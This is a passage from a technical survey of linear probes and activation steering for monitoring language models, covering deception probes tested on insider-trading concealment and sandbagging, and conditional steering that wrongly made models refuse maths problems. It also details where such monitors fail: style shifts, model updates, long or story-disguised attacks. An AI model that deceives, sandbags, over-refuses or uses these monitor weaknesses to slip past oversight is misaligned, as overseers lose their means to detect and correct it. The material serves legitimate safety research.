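Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, reported some of the best results for probes outside their training data. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained probes for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct using two datasets. One paired instructions to be honest with instructions to be deceptive, and the other contained replies to simple role-playing scenarios. The researchers tested the probes on more realistic cases, such as the model concealing insider trading or deliberately doing badly on safety evaluations.

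AUROC ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. With the threshold set for a 1% false positive rate on chat unrelated to deception, the probe caught 95% to 99% of deceptive replies. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues still considered this insufficient as a robust defence. The 1% rate is weak evidence of how often the probe flags harmless text that resembles deception. Later work cited in *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) found that such probes often flag fiction and role-play.

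In August 2026, a researcher tried a similar method on five smaller open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. The researcher ran Apollo's published replies through each model, trained a probe on each of three datasets (role-playing, insider trading and sandbagging) and tested it on the other two. Average AUROC was 0.88 to 0.91 on held-out examples from the training dataset and 0.468 across the 30 tests on the other datasets.

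Probes trained on role-playing and tested on sandbagging did worst, with AUROCs of 0.157 to 0.273. The other 25 tests averaged about 0.52, close to chance, so transfer was generally poor. Reversing the role-playing probes' scores would have given AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.84 on sandbagging, but a developer would need labelled examples from the new dataset to know that the scores needed reversing. Probes trained on sandbagging itself reached 0.99 to 1.00 even in the smallest model, which suggests that they relied partly on a shortcut.

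These results don't refute Apollo's, which also came from scenarios outside the training data. The 70-billion-parameter model had written all the replies, so the smaller models were processing another model's lies and had no intention of their own to deceive. Model size could also have affected the results.

Natarajan and colleagues removed the first of these differences by testing probes on replies that Gemma-2-9B had written itself. They trained the probes on Apollo's instruction pairs. AUROC was 0.984 in a game where the model had to lie convincingly, but 0.518 on sandbagging and 0.374 on a dataset that pressured the model to contradict known facts. When they trained and tested within a single dataset, AUROC was at least 0.993 on nine of ten. Nearly every dataset therefore had some signal or shortcut that separated the classes, but probes trained on the general honesty instructions often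 didn't detect it.

Across 2,000 probes, the wording of those instructions explained 70.6% of the variance in performance, while the choice among three layers explained 2.7% and the choice of tokens 0.6%. Instructions aimed at particular kinds of deception raised AUROC to 0.697 on the pressure set and 0.657 on sandbagging. These gains are probably somewhat overstated, because Natarajan and colleagues picked the best instruction for each dataset by its test score.

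### Changes of style and subject

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) tested deception probes on four Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The probes had an AUROC of at least 0.998 on ordinary test data, but it fell sharply when the style of the text changed. A published summary of the paper lists eight styles, including pirate talk, slang and sarcasm, and gives average AUROCs of 0.759 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.485 for the largest.

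Training on varied styles almost eliminated the problem. Probes trained on the original data plus four of the styles scored 0.979 and 0.983 on the other four styles in the same two models. The larger model's hidden states had therefore already contained a usable signal, but the probe had learned a different one because its training set was narrow. The test does not show that the probe detects deception itself, because the data again relied on instructions to be honest or to lie.

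Varying the style of the training data also does not make a probe transfer to new subjects. The paper found that probes trained on one kind of deception transferred poorly to others, and a mismatch between layers did not explain the failure. Even within one kind of deception, a single principal component gave an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.80, whereas five or more recovered most of the signal.

Yoo and Skapars got better transfer with a small set of principal components. Measuring how well each component separates honest from deceptive examples, in either the old data or the new, is not enough to identify that set. Their original probe gave the most weight to directions that seemed to encode surface features of the training set, so choosing components by their held-out score on that set could favour the wrong ones.

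Some probes do transfer well. McKenzie and colleagues trained probes on synthetic high-stakes conversations, and these did about as well on varied real-world data as medium-sized language models used as monitors. Although the probes ranked conversations well, David and Fomin quote a recall of 43% for them at a 1% false positive rate, compared with about 55% for the best language-model monitor. Single words could also mislead the probes. McKenzie and colleagues found that they classified "I took my food delivery via the emergency exit" as high-stakes.

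### Long prompts

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained most of their probes for detecting cyberattack requests on short prompts, then tested them on far longer ones. The long harmless test prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, mostly code. In the long attack prompts, a harmful request came before, after or within similar code.

| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
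|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean of all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| MultiMax probe | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Attention within ten-token windows, highest window | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify the prompt | 6.1% | 0.7% |

The mean fails because of the dilution described earlier, and learned attention weights have the same problem. A 50-token request receives half of the total weight only if each of its tokens weighs 19 times as much as a harmless token in a 1,000-token prompt, or about 18,000 times as much in a 900,000-token prompt. Training a probe on short prompts does not require it to learn such extreme weights.

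MultiMax avoids this dilution by adding up the highest token score from each of several learned scoring vectors. But it caused more false alarms, and a version with 20 vectors flagged 82% of the long harmless prompts. Averaging scores within short windows before taking the maximum kept both kinds of error low. An attention probe trained on long prompts also worked, but took 22 times as much compute to train. AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites and tests programs, independently produced designs similar to MultiMax.

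No probe design performed best on every test. The windowed probe missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns and 42% of attacks that another model had disguised as stories. All of these probes read the user's prompt, and Kramár and colleagues did not test whether they could flag a reply while it was being generated.

Combining the probe with a prompted classifier (a language model asked whether the request is an attack) reduced errors further. The combined system uses the probe's classification when the score is very low or very high and sends the remaining prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. When it sent about 8% of prompts to Flash, it had a lower error than either classifier alone. A cheaper setting matched or beat Flash at roughly one-fiftieth of Flash's cost, though most of the error bars overlapped.

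### When the model changes

A probe depends on the hidden states of one version of a model. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two open models to detect harmfulness, high stakes, personal data and refusals, then updated the models without changing the probes. Quantisation, which stores the weights with less precision to save memory, had little effect on the probes' performance. It lowered AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of cases and never pushed it below 0.70.

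Fine-tuning with LoRA adapters lowered the probes' AUROC by at least 0.05 in 43% of cases and pushed it below 0.70 in 14%. When Duan trained an adapter on an already quantised model, AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 54% of cases. Probes for personal data were the most fragile, and those for refusals were the most stable.

A small fall in AUROC can come with a much larger fall in recall at a low false positive rate. Across all updates, the high-stakes probes lost a median of 0.014 in AUROC but 12 percentage points of recall at a 1% false positive rate. The recall figure is imprecise because, with roughly 150 harmless test examples, a 1% rate depends on one or two of them. If an update raises every score by the same amount, AUROC stays the same, but a fixed threshold produces more false alarms.

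Most of these probes were no longer aligned with the hidden states, which still contained the information. Probes retrained on the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. Duan also repaired probes without labels by running the same prompts through the old and new models, fitting a linear map from the new hidden states to the old ones, and applying the original probe to the mapped states. This repaired all 111 stale cases, though a case counted as repaired if it regained half of the lost AUROC or reached an AUROC of 0.70. The method requires the old model or its saved hidden states.

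Longer training may do more lasting damage to probe accuracy. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, followed probes that read which item a prompt had assigned to which name. During reinforcement learning on programming tasks, the accuracy of a probe trained on the original model fell from 0.864 to 0.714. Accuracy fell only to 0.792 when probes were retrained at each stage, so retraining recovered about half of the loss. A developer who updates a model should test its probes again before relying on them.

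### Setting the threshold on harmless traffic

To set a threshold, a developer chooses a tolerable false positive rate, scores a large sample of harmless traffic with the probe, and places the threshold at the matching percentile of those scores, such as the 99th for a 1% rate. Real cases of the behaviour, which are usually scarcer, are then needed only to measure recall.

When data is scarce, cross-validation can score text that the probe was not trained on. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) set one of its thresholds this way. It scored each error-free example with a probe fitted to the other parts of the data, then took the 99th percentile of these scores.

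Kramár and colleagues instead chose the threshold that minimised a weighted sum of errors on short validation prompts. A false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack and 25 times as much as a false alarm on a harmless security question. These weights make the developer's priorities explicit, but they don't guarantee a particular false positive rate.

A public dataset is only a rough substitute for real traffic. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set the thresholds of two Anthropic safety systems so that each refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. On production traffic, one refused 0.073% and the other 0.038%. They tested their final system, which combines a probe with a language-model classifier, in a month-long shadow deployment, where it scored real conversations without blocking them.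 It would have refused 0.05% of this traffic. That figure includes any harmful requests it flagged, so it would have wrongly refused at most about 0.05% of harmless ones.

Even a representative sample leaves the true rate uncertain. If the threshold is the k-th highest score among n independent harmless texts, the false positive rate on new texts from the same source follows a known distribution:

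false positive rate ~ Beta(k, n + 1 − k), with mean k/(n + 1)

If the threshold is the tenth-highest of 1,000 scores, the false-positive rate averages 1.0%, but in 95% of such samples it falls between about 0.5% and 1.7%. With the hundredth-highest of 10,000 scores, the range narrows to 0.8% to 1.2%. *Detection-Efficient Watermarking for Vision–Language Agents via Risk-Constrained Strength Allocation* (2026) shows a similar spread for watermark detection. Over 20 random splits of the data, thresholds meant to give 5% false positives gave between 2.4% and 8.6%, although some of that spread came from the limited size of the test sets.

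A test that finds no false alarms also needs a confidence interval. *TANGO* (2026) found no false alarms in 500 texts with its watermark detector, which is still compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 0.74% at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% by the same method would take about 3,700 texts without a false alarm.

### One threshold for every length

A threshold chosen for one length of text can fail badly at another. *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) shows this with simulated scores for detecting AI-written text. A threshold set for a 1% false positive rate on scores averaged across 200 tokens had a 29.5% false positive rate on 10-token passages.

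This is because an average over fewer tokens varies more. The threshold lies 2.33 standard deviations above the mean at 200 tokens. At 10 tokens the standard deviation is √20, or about 4.5, times as large, so the same threshold lies only 0.52 standard deviations above the mean. A gate that averages over all tokens so far would therefore be most prone to false alarms at the start of each reply. Separate thresholds for each length brought the false-alarm rate back to 1%, but recall at 10 tokens fell from 52.5% to 4.3%. A gate might do better to wait for more text before acting on an average.

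### Scores as probabilities

A percentile threshold works even if the probe's scores aren't accurate probabilities, but a gate that intervenes more strongly as the estimated probability rises needs them to be. To check calibration, a developer can group replies by score and compare each group's average score with the share of its replies that show the behaviour. If the probe is well calibrated, about 80% of the replies that score around 0.8 will show it.

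If the behaviour is rarer in use than in training, the odds need correcting:

odds in use = odds from the probe × (prior odds in use / prior odds in training)

Suppose a probe trained on equal numbers of positives and negatives returns 0.82, and the behaviour occurs in 1% of real replies. The probe's odds are 0.82/0.18 ≈ 4.56. Multiplying them by the real odds of the behaviour, 1/99, gives 0.046, or a probability of about 4%. For a probe with a sigmoid output, subtracting ln 99 ≈ 4.6 from the constant b has the same effect. The correction assumes that flattering and harmless replies in real use each look like their counterparts in training. If they don't, the developer needs labelled examples from real use to recalibrate the scores.

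### False alarms at every token

If each harmless token has a probability f of triggering the gate, and the errors are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in n tokens is:

P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If the probe wrongly flags each token with probability f = 1%, independently of the others, a harmless reply of n = 500 tokens has a 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ = 99.3% chance of at least one false alarm. A threshold that seems strict would interrupt almost every harmless reply, on average five times.

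| False positive rate per token | 50-token reply | 500-token reply | 2,000-token reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 39.5% | 99.3% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 4.9% | 39.4% | 86.5% |
| 0.002% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 3.9% |

To keep false alarms to 1% of 500-token replies, the gate could afford only about one false trigger per 50,000 tokens.

Errors on neighbouring tokens are rarely independent, because neighbouring tokens have similar hidden states and a sensitive topic can raise the score for a whole paragraph. The same number of false triggers is therefore concentrated in fewer replies than if the errors were independent. In the extreme case, the gate would trigger on every token of 1% of replies and on none of the others. Because the per-token rate doesn't determine how many replies the gate will disturb, the developer has to run the gate over complete harmless replies and count those with at least one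 trigger.

A threshold chosen on finished replies may not suit a live gate. *TRACE* (2026) compares two detectors of harmful replies that score text as it appears. One of them, Kelp, judges a finished reply by its last token, but in live use takes the highest score so far. A reply that scores above the threshold in the middle and below it at the end would therefore pass when judged as a finished reply but be flagged in live use. The paper's own score avoids this problem because it is a cumulative risk that can't fall as the reply continues, so its final value is also its highest.

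Requiring several hits reduces false alarms, but the effect depends on how the errors cluster. If errors are independent and occur at 1% of tokens, a rule that requires two hits anywhere in a 500-token reply still triggers in 96% of harmless replies. Under the same assumption, requiring three hits in a row would almost eliminate false alarms. The next table compares independent errors with clustered ones, where 80% of false hits are followed by another and the overall rate is still 1%.

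| Rule | Replies with a false alarm, independent errors | Replies with a false alarm, clustered errors |
|---|---|---|
| One hit | 99.3% | 64% |
| Three hits in a row | 0.05% | 48% |

Clustered hits make the one-hit rule look better and remove most of the benefit of requiring three in a row, because three hits on the same alarming phrase provide little more evidence than one.

Smoothing also helps less when scores are correlated. Averaging 16 independent scores cuts their standard deviation to 25% of its original value. If each score has a correlation of 0.3 with the next, and the correlation fades steadily with distance, the standard deviation falls to 33%. With a correlation of 0.9, it falls only to 78%.

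Smoothing helped Anthropic's probes. Cunningham and colleagues trained them on averages over 16 consecutive tokens, so that a single spike in the score couldn't get a whole conversation flagged. At the same refusal rate, combining this with a training loss that emphasised the highest-scoring passages let fewer attacks through than either change alone. In live use, they replaced the 16-token average with an exponential moving average, which requires storing only one number between tokens.

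*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* describes a probe meant to require evidence from several passages. It averages scores over 16-token windows and judges a conversation by the mean of its eight highest windows. A training penalty also discourages isolated spikes in harmless conversations. At a 1% false positive rate, the method caught about 36% more harmful biological requests, in relative terms, than strong earlier probes for live text. The gains were small on general high-stakes conversations, which were much shorter. However, the eight windows can all come from a single 23-token passage, because neighbouring windows share 15 of their 16 tokens.

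Smoothing also delays the gate. In live use, that probe's moving average gives each new window score a weight of 0.1. After a sudden jump, the average takes seven tokens to cover half the distance to the new level and 22 to cover 90%. By then the model may have finished the sentence that the gate was meant to prevent. With a larger weight, the average would respond faster but be less smooth.

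## Changing the hidden state

Once the gate triggers, an edit to the hidden state needs a direction and a length. The common methods differ mainly in how they set the length.

The table applies four of them to the same hidden state, h = (2, 1). The probe has w = (3, 4) and b = 0, so the score is w·h = 10. The unit vector along w is v = (0.6, 0.8), and n = (0.8, −0.6) is the unit vector along the part of h perpendicular to v.

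| Edit | Formula | New state | Its length | Its score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | h | (2, 1) | 2.24 | 10 |
| Addition, α = −1 | h + αv | (1.4, 0.2) | 1.41 | 5 |
| Addition, α = −3 | h + αv | (0.2, −1.4) | 1.41 | −5 |
| Removal | h − (v·h)v | (0.8, −0.6) | 1.00 | 0 |
| Smallest edit to a score of τ = 0 | h + (τ − w·h − b)w/‖w‖² | (0.8, −0.6) | 1.00 | 0 |
| Rotation to a cosine of γ = 0 | ‖h‖(γv + √(1 − γ²) n) | (1.79, −1.34) | 2.24 | 0 |

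### Adding a vector

Addition moves every hidden state the same distance in the same direction. With α = −2, the state in the table would reach a score of 0. But a harmless state already at 0 would drop to −10, and a state at 30 would only fall to 20.

The right α also depends on the layer. *Angular Steering* (Vu and Nguyen, 2025) shows that hidden states get longer with depth. Adding a vector of length 10 at right angles to a hidden state turns it by 27° if the state has length 20, but by only 3° if it has length 200.

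Adding vectors at many layers can make the text incoherent. *End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation* (Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues, 2025) used contrastive activation addition to make the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model less toxic. Without steering, 4.3% of the model's completions were toxic. Adding the vector at the middle layer made no clear difference (4.7%). Adding vectors at every layer cut the share to 0.07%, because the model produced gibberish, which is rarely toxic. Its perplexity on Wikipedia text, which measures how badly it predicts each next token, rose from 8.5 to over 1,000. Its accuracy on MMLU, a four-option exam, fell from 48% to 23%, which is no better than guessing.

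### Removing a direction

Removal (ablation) sets the hidden state's component along v to zero. There is no strength to tune, but the basic formula can't partially suppress a behaviour. Researchers also use removal to test whether a behaviour depends on a direction.

Removing a hidden state's component along v sets that component to zero, which may not be a neutral value. If harmless replies have an average component of 5 along v, removal shifts their average by 5 units. A program can instead set the component to the harmless average m by replacing h with h − (v·h − m)v.

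A more serious problem is that the model may also use the direction for other computation. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), a linear probe detected one type of model failure with 71.6% balanced accuracy, but none of 29 fixed-steering configurations corrected it. The failure direction overlapped by 85% to 88% with computation the task required. Erasing the concept with LEACE, which removes the information a linear probe could read, lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points.

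### The smallest edit that reaches a target

Suppose the program should bring the probe's score to a target τ while changing the hidden state as little as possible. It needs the shortest δ for which:

w·(h + δ) + b = τ

Any δ has a part along w and a part perpendicular to w. The perpendicular part makes the edit longer without changing the score, so the shortest edit has none and must be a multiple of w, δ = cw. Substituting this gives w·h + c‖w‖² + b = τ, because w·w = ‖w‖². Solving for c gives:

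δ = (τ − w·h − b)w / ‖w‖²

In the example, w·h = 10 and ‖w‖² = 25. For a target of 0, c = −10/25 = −0.4 and δ = (−1.2, −1.6), an edit of length 2. The new state is (0.8, −0.6), whose score is 2.4 − 2.4 = 0. Removal gives the same result because the target and b are both 0. If the probe ends in a sigmoid, τ is the target for the raw score, so a probability of 0.3 requires τ = ln(0.3/0.7) ≈ −0.85.

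The smallest edit is certain to change the probe's score but may not change the behaviour. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the class means differed by 1 on both axes, and the whitened probe used w = (10, 0.1) because the second axis was noisy. The smallest edit that closes the gap between the classes' mean scores is about (1.01, 0.01), which hardly changes the hidden state along the second axis. If later layers use the second axis to produce the behaviour, the edit will have almost no effect on the text. Adding a difference-of-means vector would change the hidden state along both axes.

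### MERA

Hedström, Amoukou and colleagues (2025), in *To Steer or Not to Steer?*, use the smallest edit in a method for correcting mistakes, MERA. They train a linear probe at each layer to predict the model's error, defined as 1 minus the probability it gives to the correct answer. If the predicted error is at or below a threshold, MERA leaves the state alone. Otherwise it moves the state just far enough to reach the threshold:

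length of the push = (predicted error − threshold) / ‖w‖

The size of the change equals the hidden state's distance from the boundary where the predicted error equals the threshold.

Hedström and colleagues choose the threshold by trying ten values on separate calibration data. They keep the value that raises accuracy most, provided the gain exceeds a margin for chance. Otherwise, MERA doesn't steer. The margin is wide for small samples. By their formula, with 250 calibration examples and 99% confidence, accuracy would have to rise by more than 12 percentage points.

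The tests covered five datasets and six small models, with each model's answer read in two ways. Accuracy rose in 24 of the 60 results, stayed the same in 34 and fell very slightly in two. The largest gains closed 87% of the gap to perfect accuracy. Adding the weights of a logistic probe without this scaling was far less predictable. For one Llama model classifying spam, it closed 88% of the gap when the answer was read from the end of the prompt, but reduced accuracy to zero when the answer was read from the generated text.

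All of these tests had a fixed set of possible answers, so they don't show what MERA does to open-ended text. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues, 2026) also objects that MERA assumes the text it should leave alone resembles the target text. The paper's alternative scales any edit token by token, using a gate trained on separate examples of text to leave alone.

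### Rotating the state

Rotation changes the angle between a hidden state and v without changing the state's length. Vu and Nguyen argue for rotation because many current models rescale each hidden state to a standard length before every attention and MLP step, so those steps depend mostly on the state's direction.

In the table, removal and rotation produce states with the same direction, so the next attention step receives the same input from both. But that step adds its output to a state of length 1 after removal and 2.24 after rotation, so it changes the direction of the shorter state more.

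*A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) tested the separate roles of a hidden state's direction and length in seven models. Probes worked about as well on states scaled to length 1 as on the originals, while probes that saw only the length were close to chance. Length still mattered for fluency. After a strong rotation, to a cosine of 0.7 with the concept direction, making the states 20% longer cut perplexity by a factor of up to 1.8 and barely changed the effect on the behaviour.

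They suggest that a strong rotation leaves less room for other information, which is consistent with the geometry. If a state starts perpendicular to v, rotating it to a cosine of 0.7 with v shrinks everything else in it to √(1 − 0.49), or 71%, of its former size. Making the result 20% longer raises this to 86%. That was the largest increase they tried, so a bigger one might have worked better.

Vu and Nguyen rotate hidden states within one fixed plane instead of choosing a plane for each state. Models with 7 to 14 billion parameters stayed coherent at every angle, but two 3-billion-parameter models often produced incoherent text. Rotating only the states that had a positive component along the behaviour's direction largely prevented the incoherence. One of the small models still lost accuracy on standard benchmarks at angles covering about a third of the circle.

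### Mapping one distribution onto another

Addition can give unwanted states the average of desirable ones, but it can't change how widely they spread. LinEAS, the method of Rodríguez and colleagues, therefore scales and shifts each coordinate z of the hidden state:

T(z) = ωz + β

Suppose a coordinate has the values 1, 2 and 3 on toxic sentences and 4, 6 and 8 on harmless ones. Adding the difference between the averages, which is 4, to the toxic values gives 5, 6 and 7. These have the right average but too little spread. Multiplying the toxic values by ω = 2 and then adding β = 2 gives exactly 4, 6 and 8.

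The map is trained by sorting both sets of values, pairing them in order of size, and minimising the average squared difference between the pairs, which is a squared Wasserstein distance. These distances are summed over all coordinates and layers, and all the maps are trained together. Maps fitted separately can overcorrect, because an edit at one layer changes what the later layers receive.

LinEAS, trained on only 32 toxic and 32 harmless sentences, reduced toxic completions in Gemma-2-2B from 4.0% to 0.7% and lowered MMLU accuracy by less than one percentage point. Adding vectors at every layer reduced toxicity about as much but halved MMLU accuracy to 27%. Training LinEAS took about nine minutes, compared with four seconds for a simpler probe-based shift.

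LinEAS matches each coordinate separately, without accounting for how coordinates vary together. If two coordinates are always equal in harmless text, the mapped states can have the right range of values for each coordinate even though the two values differ. Training for 10,000 steps gradually degraded the model, while training for 1,000 did not.

### Which examples supply the direction

A direction for steering towards emojis could come from replies full of emojis or from prompts that ask for them. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (Ye, Ran and colleagues, 2026) compared such sources in three models. The target behaviours included mentioning a given object, writing in a given style and refusing. A steered reply counted as a success only if it showed the target behaviour and stayed readable.

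| Text supplying the hidden states | Last token | Average over tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt asking for the behaviour | 0.476 | 0.333 |
| Prompt and answer | 0.248 | 0.426 |
| Answer alone | 0.216 | 0.198 |

The best source contained no example of the behaviour. Ye and colleagues conclude that a good steering vector captures what the model is about to do, which matters more than what the text already looks like. An average over prompt and answer probably works fairly well because it includes many states just before an emoji. In Qwen2.5-7B, it did slightly better than the prompt's last token. Each score is the best from a search over layers and strengths, so it shows how well a source can work rather than what a first attempt would achieve.

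One way to get a cleaner vector is to use prompts that stop just before the behaviour. For a vector about dogs, the prompt might contain an instruction, several answers about dogs, and then a final question with the unfinished reply "During the week, I feel less stressed with my". Subtracting the hidden state for the final question and unfinished reply alone from the hidden state for the full prompt removes information unrelated to dogs.

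A control loop whose probe learned from finished replies may therefore need a separate vector for the push.

### Choosing layers and tokens

*In-Distribution Steering* (Vogels, Wong and colleagues, 2025) steers only at layers where the steering vector separates the two classes with an F1 above 0.7. It calculates F1 on the same examples that produced the vector, so a layer could pass the threshold partly because the vector overfits those examples.

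LinEAS can select layers automatically by penalising the number of coordinates it changes. In Qwen-7B, changing about 1% of coordinates reduced toxicity as much as changing all of them. In Gemma-2-2B, one type of penalty favoured layers 14 to 16 and another favoured layers 5, 8 and 9, so there may be no single right layer.

Methods also differ in which tokens they edit. MERA edits the prompt and the reply, while Ye and colleagues edit only the reply, which leaves the model's representation of the question unchanged. In the vLLM plug-in by Ko and colleagues, a configuration file sets the method, vector, layers and strength, and each request can override them.

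### Too weak or too strong

Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, generated 1.4 million steered replies from three small models, covering 150 concepts at many steering strengths. A language model classified each reply as one of three outcomes. With a vector for emojis, for example, too little strength gives an ordinary answer, a suitable strength gives an answer with emojis, and too much gives a row of emojis and no answer.

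As steering strength increased, the success rate rose and then fell. Averaged over all strengths, only 11% to 23% of replies succeeded, depending on the model and method. A well-chosen strength can do better than this, because the average includes many strengths that were far too low or too high. For some concepts, replies went from unaffected to nonsensical within a narrow range of strengths, so no single strength works for every concept.

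In two of the models, probe vectors needed about 20 times the strength of difference-of-means vectors. Part of this gap may come from the vectors' different lengths, since α multiplies the vector at its original length. Strengths are easier to compare when the vectors have length 1.

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) suggests searching for a steering strength in two steps. A developer first finds the strength at which the output clearly breaks down, for example by no longer depending on the prompt. From the lower strengths, the developer then picks the one that brings out the concept most while keeping the loss of quality within a set limit.

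In-Distribution Steering instead calculates a strength for each token. Vogels and colleagues collect hidden states from prompts where the model shows the desired behaviour and reduce them to a few principal components. They then choose the largest α for which the edited state is still typical of this group:

(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) ≤ ε²

Here x is the edited state in the reduced space, and μ and Σ are the group's mean and covariance. The left side is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance relative to the group's spread in each direction. The limit ε is the distance within which 95% of the group falls. Because x changes linearly with α, the largest allowed α is the larger root of a quadratic equation.

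In one dimension, suppose desirable states have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, so the upper limit of the normal range is about 7. The method moves a state at 1 up by 6, a state at 6 up by 1, and a state at 8 down by 1. It therefore moves states to the far edge of the normal range, not its centre. In more dimensions, the line along v may miss the range entirely, in which case the method chooses the closest point on the line.

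On average over seven datasets, In-Distribution Steering improved accuracy more than MERA in five of six models, and more than fixed strengths in all six. But it lowered accuracy in some cases, such as Llama-3.1-8B on the refusal dataset, where MERA and fixed strengths raised it. Vogels and colleagues model the normal range of hidden states at the last token of the prompt, and that range may be different in the middle of a reply.

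Fan and colleagues try to predict from the first few tokens whether a steering strength will work. Their program generates up to six tokens with steering, then runs the same tokens through the unsteered model and compares the hidden states at several layers. A classifier uses the differences to predict whether the steering will be too weak, successful or too strong. On new concepts, its F1 averaged over the three outcomes was about 0.72 for difference-of-means vectors and 0.65 to 0.69 for probe vectors. It correctly identified 87% to 93% of the cases where the steering was too strong, but misclassified 20% to 37% of the successful cases as too weak.

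These predictions are accurate enough to narrow the search for a working strength. For each prompt, the program ranks all strengths by their predicted chance of success and writes full replies for up to 20 of them, stopping when a language-model judge accepts one. The search found a working strength about 98% as often as trying every strength, while generating about 11% as many tokens. It still needs the judge and several attempts, so it suits work done in advance better than a live conversation.

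### Disrupted attention

Steering can also make a model lose track of its context. In each attention head, the current token has a query vector q and every token it can attend to has a key vector k. The head scores each of these tokens by q·k/√d, where d is the number of entries in q, and a softmax turns the scores into attention weights.

*Don't Lose Focus* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) studies steering that adds a vector λr to the query, which changes each token's attention score by λ(r·k)/√d. If two tokens have scores of 3 and 1, the attention head gives them 88% and 12% of its attention. If steering lowers the higher score by 1 and raises the other by 1, each gets 50%. Adding the same amount to both scores would leave the percentages unchanged.

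In contexts of about 250 tokens, fewer than 30 tokens received 80% of the attention. Steering often shifted attention from these tokens to the rest, and stronger steering shifted more of it. Steering the query works only by redistributing attention, so preventing every shift would also stop the steering from working. When Luo and colleagues removed the directions that accounted for just 20% of the variation in the keys, most of the steering effect disappeared.

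Key-orthogonal projection blocks only the harmful shifts in attention. On ordinary tasks, it collects the differences between the keys of important and unimportant tokens and finds their main directions. It then removes those directions from the steering vector, but only in the heads most prone to losing focus. Attention can still move among the important tokens or among the unimportant ones. The method kept over 95% of the steering effect and reduced the damage to other abilities by a factor of five to seven.

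The calculation doesn't apply directly to the other edits in this section. Changing the residual stream alters queries, keys and values together, so no single term describes how attention will shift.

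## Deciding when to intervene

An edit that suppresses a behaviour also disturbs text that needed no change. A gate limits this damage by setting how much of the edit each token receives:

h ← h + α·g(h)·v

Here v is the steering vector, α is its strength, and the gate g(h) is a number between 0 and 1 computed from a hidden state. In the previous section's example, the state was (2, 1) and v was (0.6, 0.8). With α = −2, the state moves to (0.8, −0.6) if g is 1, moves half as far, to (1.4, 0.2), if g is 0.5, and doesn't move if g is 0. Steering at every token is the case where g is always 1.

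### CAST: one decision per prompt

*Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) presents CAST, a method that makes a model refuse some requests and answer the rest. CAST uses a behaviour vector v to push the model towards refusing and a condition vector c to recognise the requests it should refuse.

To find c for harmful requests, they generated 4,050 harmful prompts in 45 categories and paired each with a harmless instruction from a public dataset, Alpaca. They averaged the hidden states over each prompt's tokens and took the first principal component of the centred averages. For a new prompt, the program compares the hidden state with its own projection onto c:

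s = cos(h, proj_c h)

g = 1 if s > θ, otherwise 0

If h = (2, 1) and c = (1, 0), the projection is (2, 0) and s is 0.89. The state (−2, 1) also gets 0.89, because its projection reverses too, to (−2, 0). The basic formula therefore measures how closely a state lies along the line through c, in either direction.

A grid search picks the layer, the threshold θ, and whether the gate opens above or below θ, since harmful prompts score lower than harmless ones at some layers. Developers can also combine conditions, for example to refuse prompts about adult content or social stereotypes, or to refuse everything except legal questions.

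CAST can fail on harmless prompts unlike those used to set it up. *AlphaSteer* (2025), which proposes a rival method, reports that CAST reduced accuracy on two sets of maths problems to 0% in every model tested. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the gate opened when similarity to c fell below the threshold. Most maths problems scored below it, so the model refused them. A gate that opens on low similarity may be especially prone to this error, because a harmless prompt on an unfamiliar subject can also have low similarity to c.

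Once the condition is met, CAST steers every later token. *C-ΔΘ* (2026), which ran CAST with its official code, notes that the code checks the condition only while processing the prompt. This adds almost no computation and suits refusals, where the request itself is the problem. But the check can't detect a problem that first appears in the reply.

Sycophancy seems to need checks after the model starts reasoning. Duszenko, Kazienko and Kocoń (2026), in *Sycophantic Anchors*, tested four reasoning models on science questions where the user suggested a wrong answer. They generated 20 continuations from before and after each sentence of the reasoning. If including a sentence lowered the share of correct final answers by at least 50 percentage points, they counted it as an anchor, the point where the model commits to the user's answer. Probes detected these anchors with a balanced accuracy of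 73% to 78% at the end of the anchor sentence, but only 55% to 68% at the end of the prompt.

The test's design may partly explain the low score at the prompt. If an anchor and an ordinary sentence come from the same reply, they share a prompt, so no probe could tell them apart at that point. The signal grew much faster in the last five tokens before the end of the anchor than earlier, so a gate that averages over many tokens could react too late.

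### DSAS: partial steering at every token

Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues replace the switch with a dial. Their method, DSAS, calculates a gate value for every token at every steered layer and uses it to blend the original state with the edited one:

h′ = (1 − g(h))·h + g(h)·T(h)

T can be any edit. If it adds αv, the result is the formula at the start of this section. To build the gate for one layer against toxic text, they:

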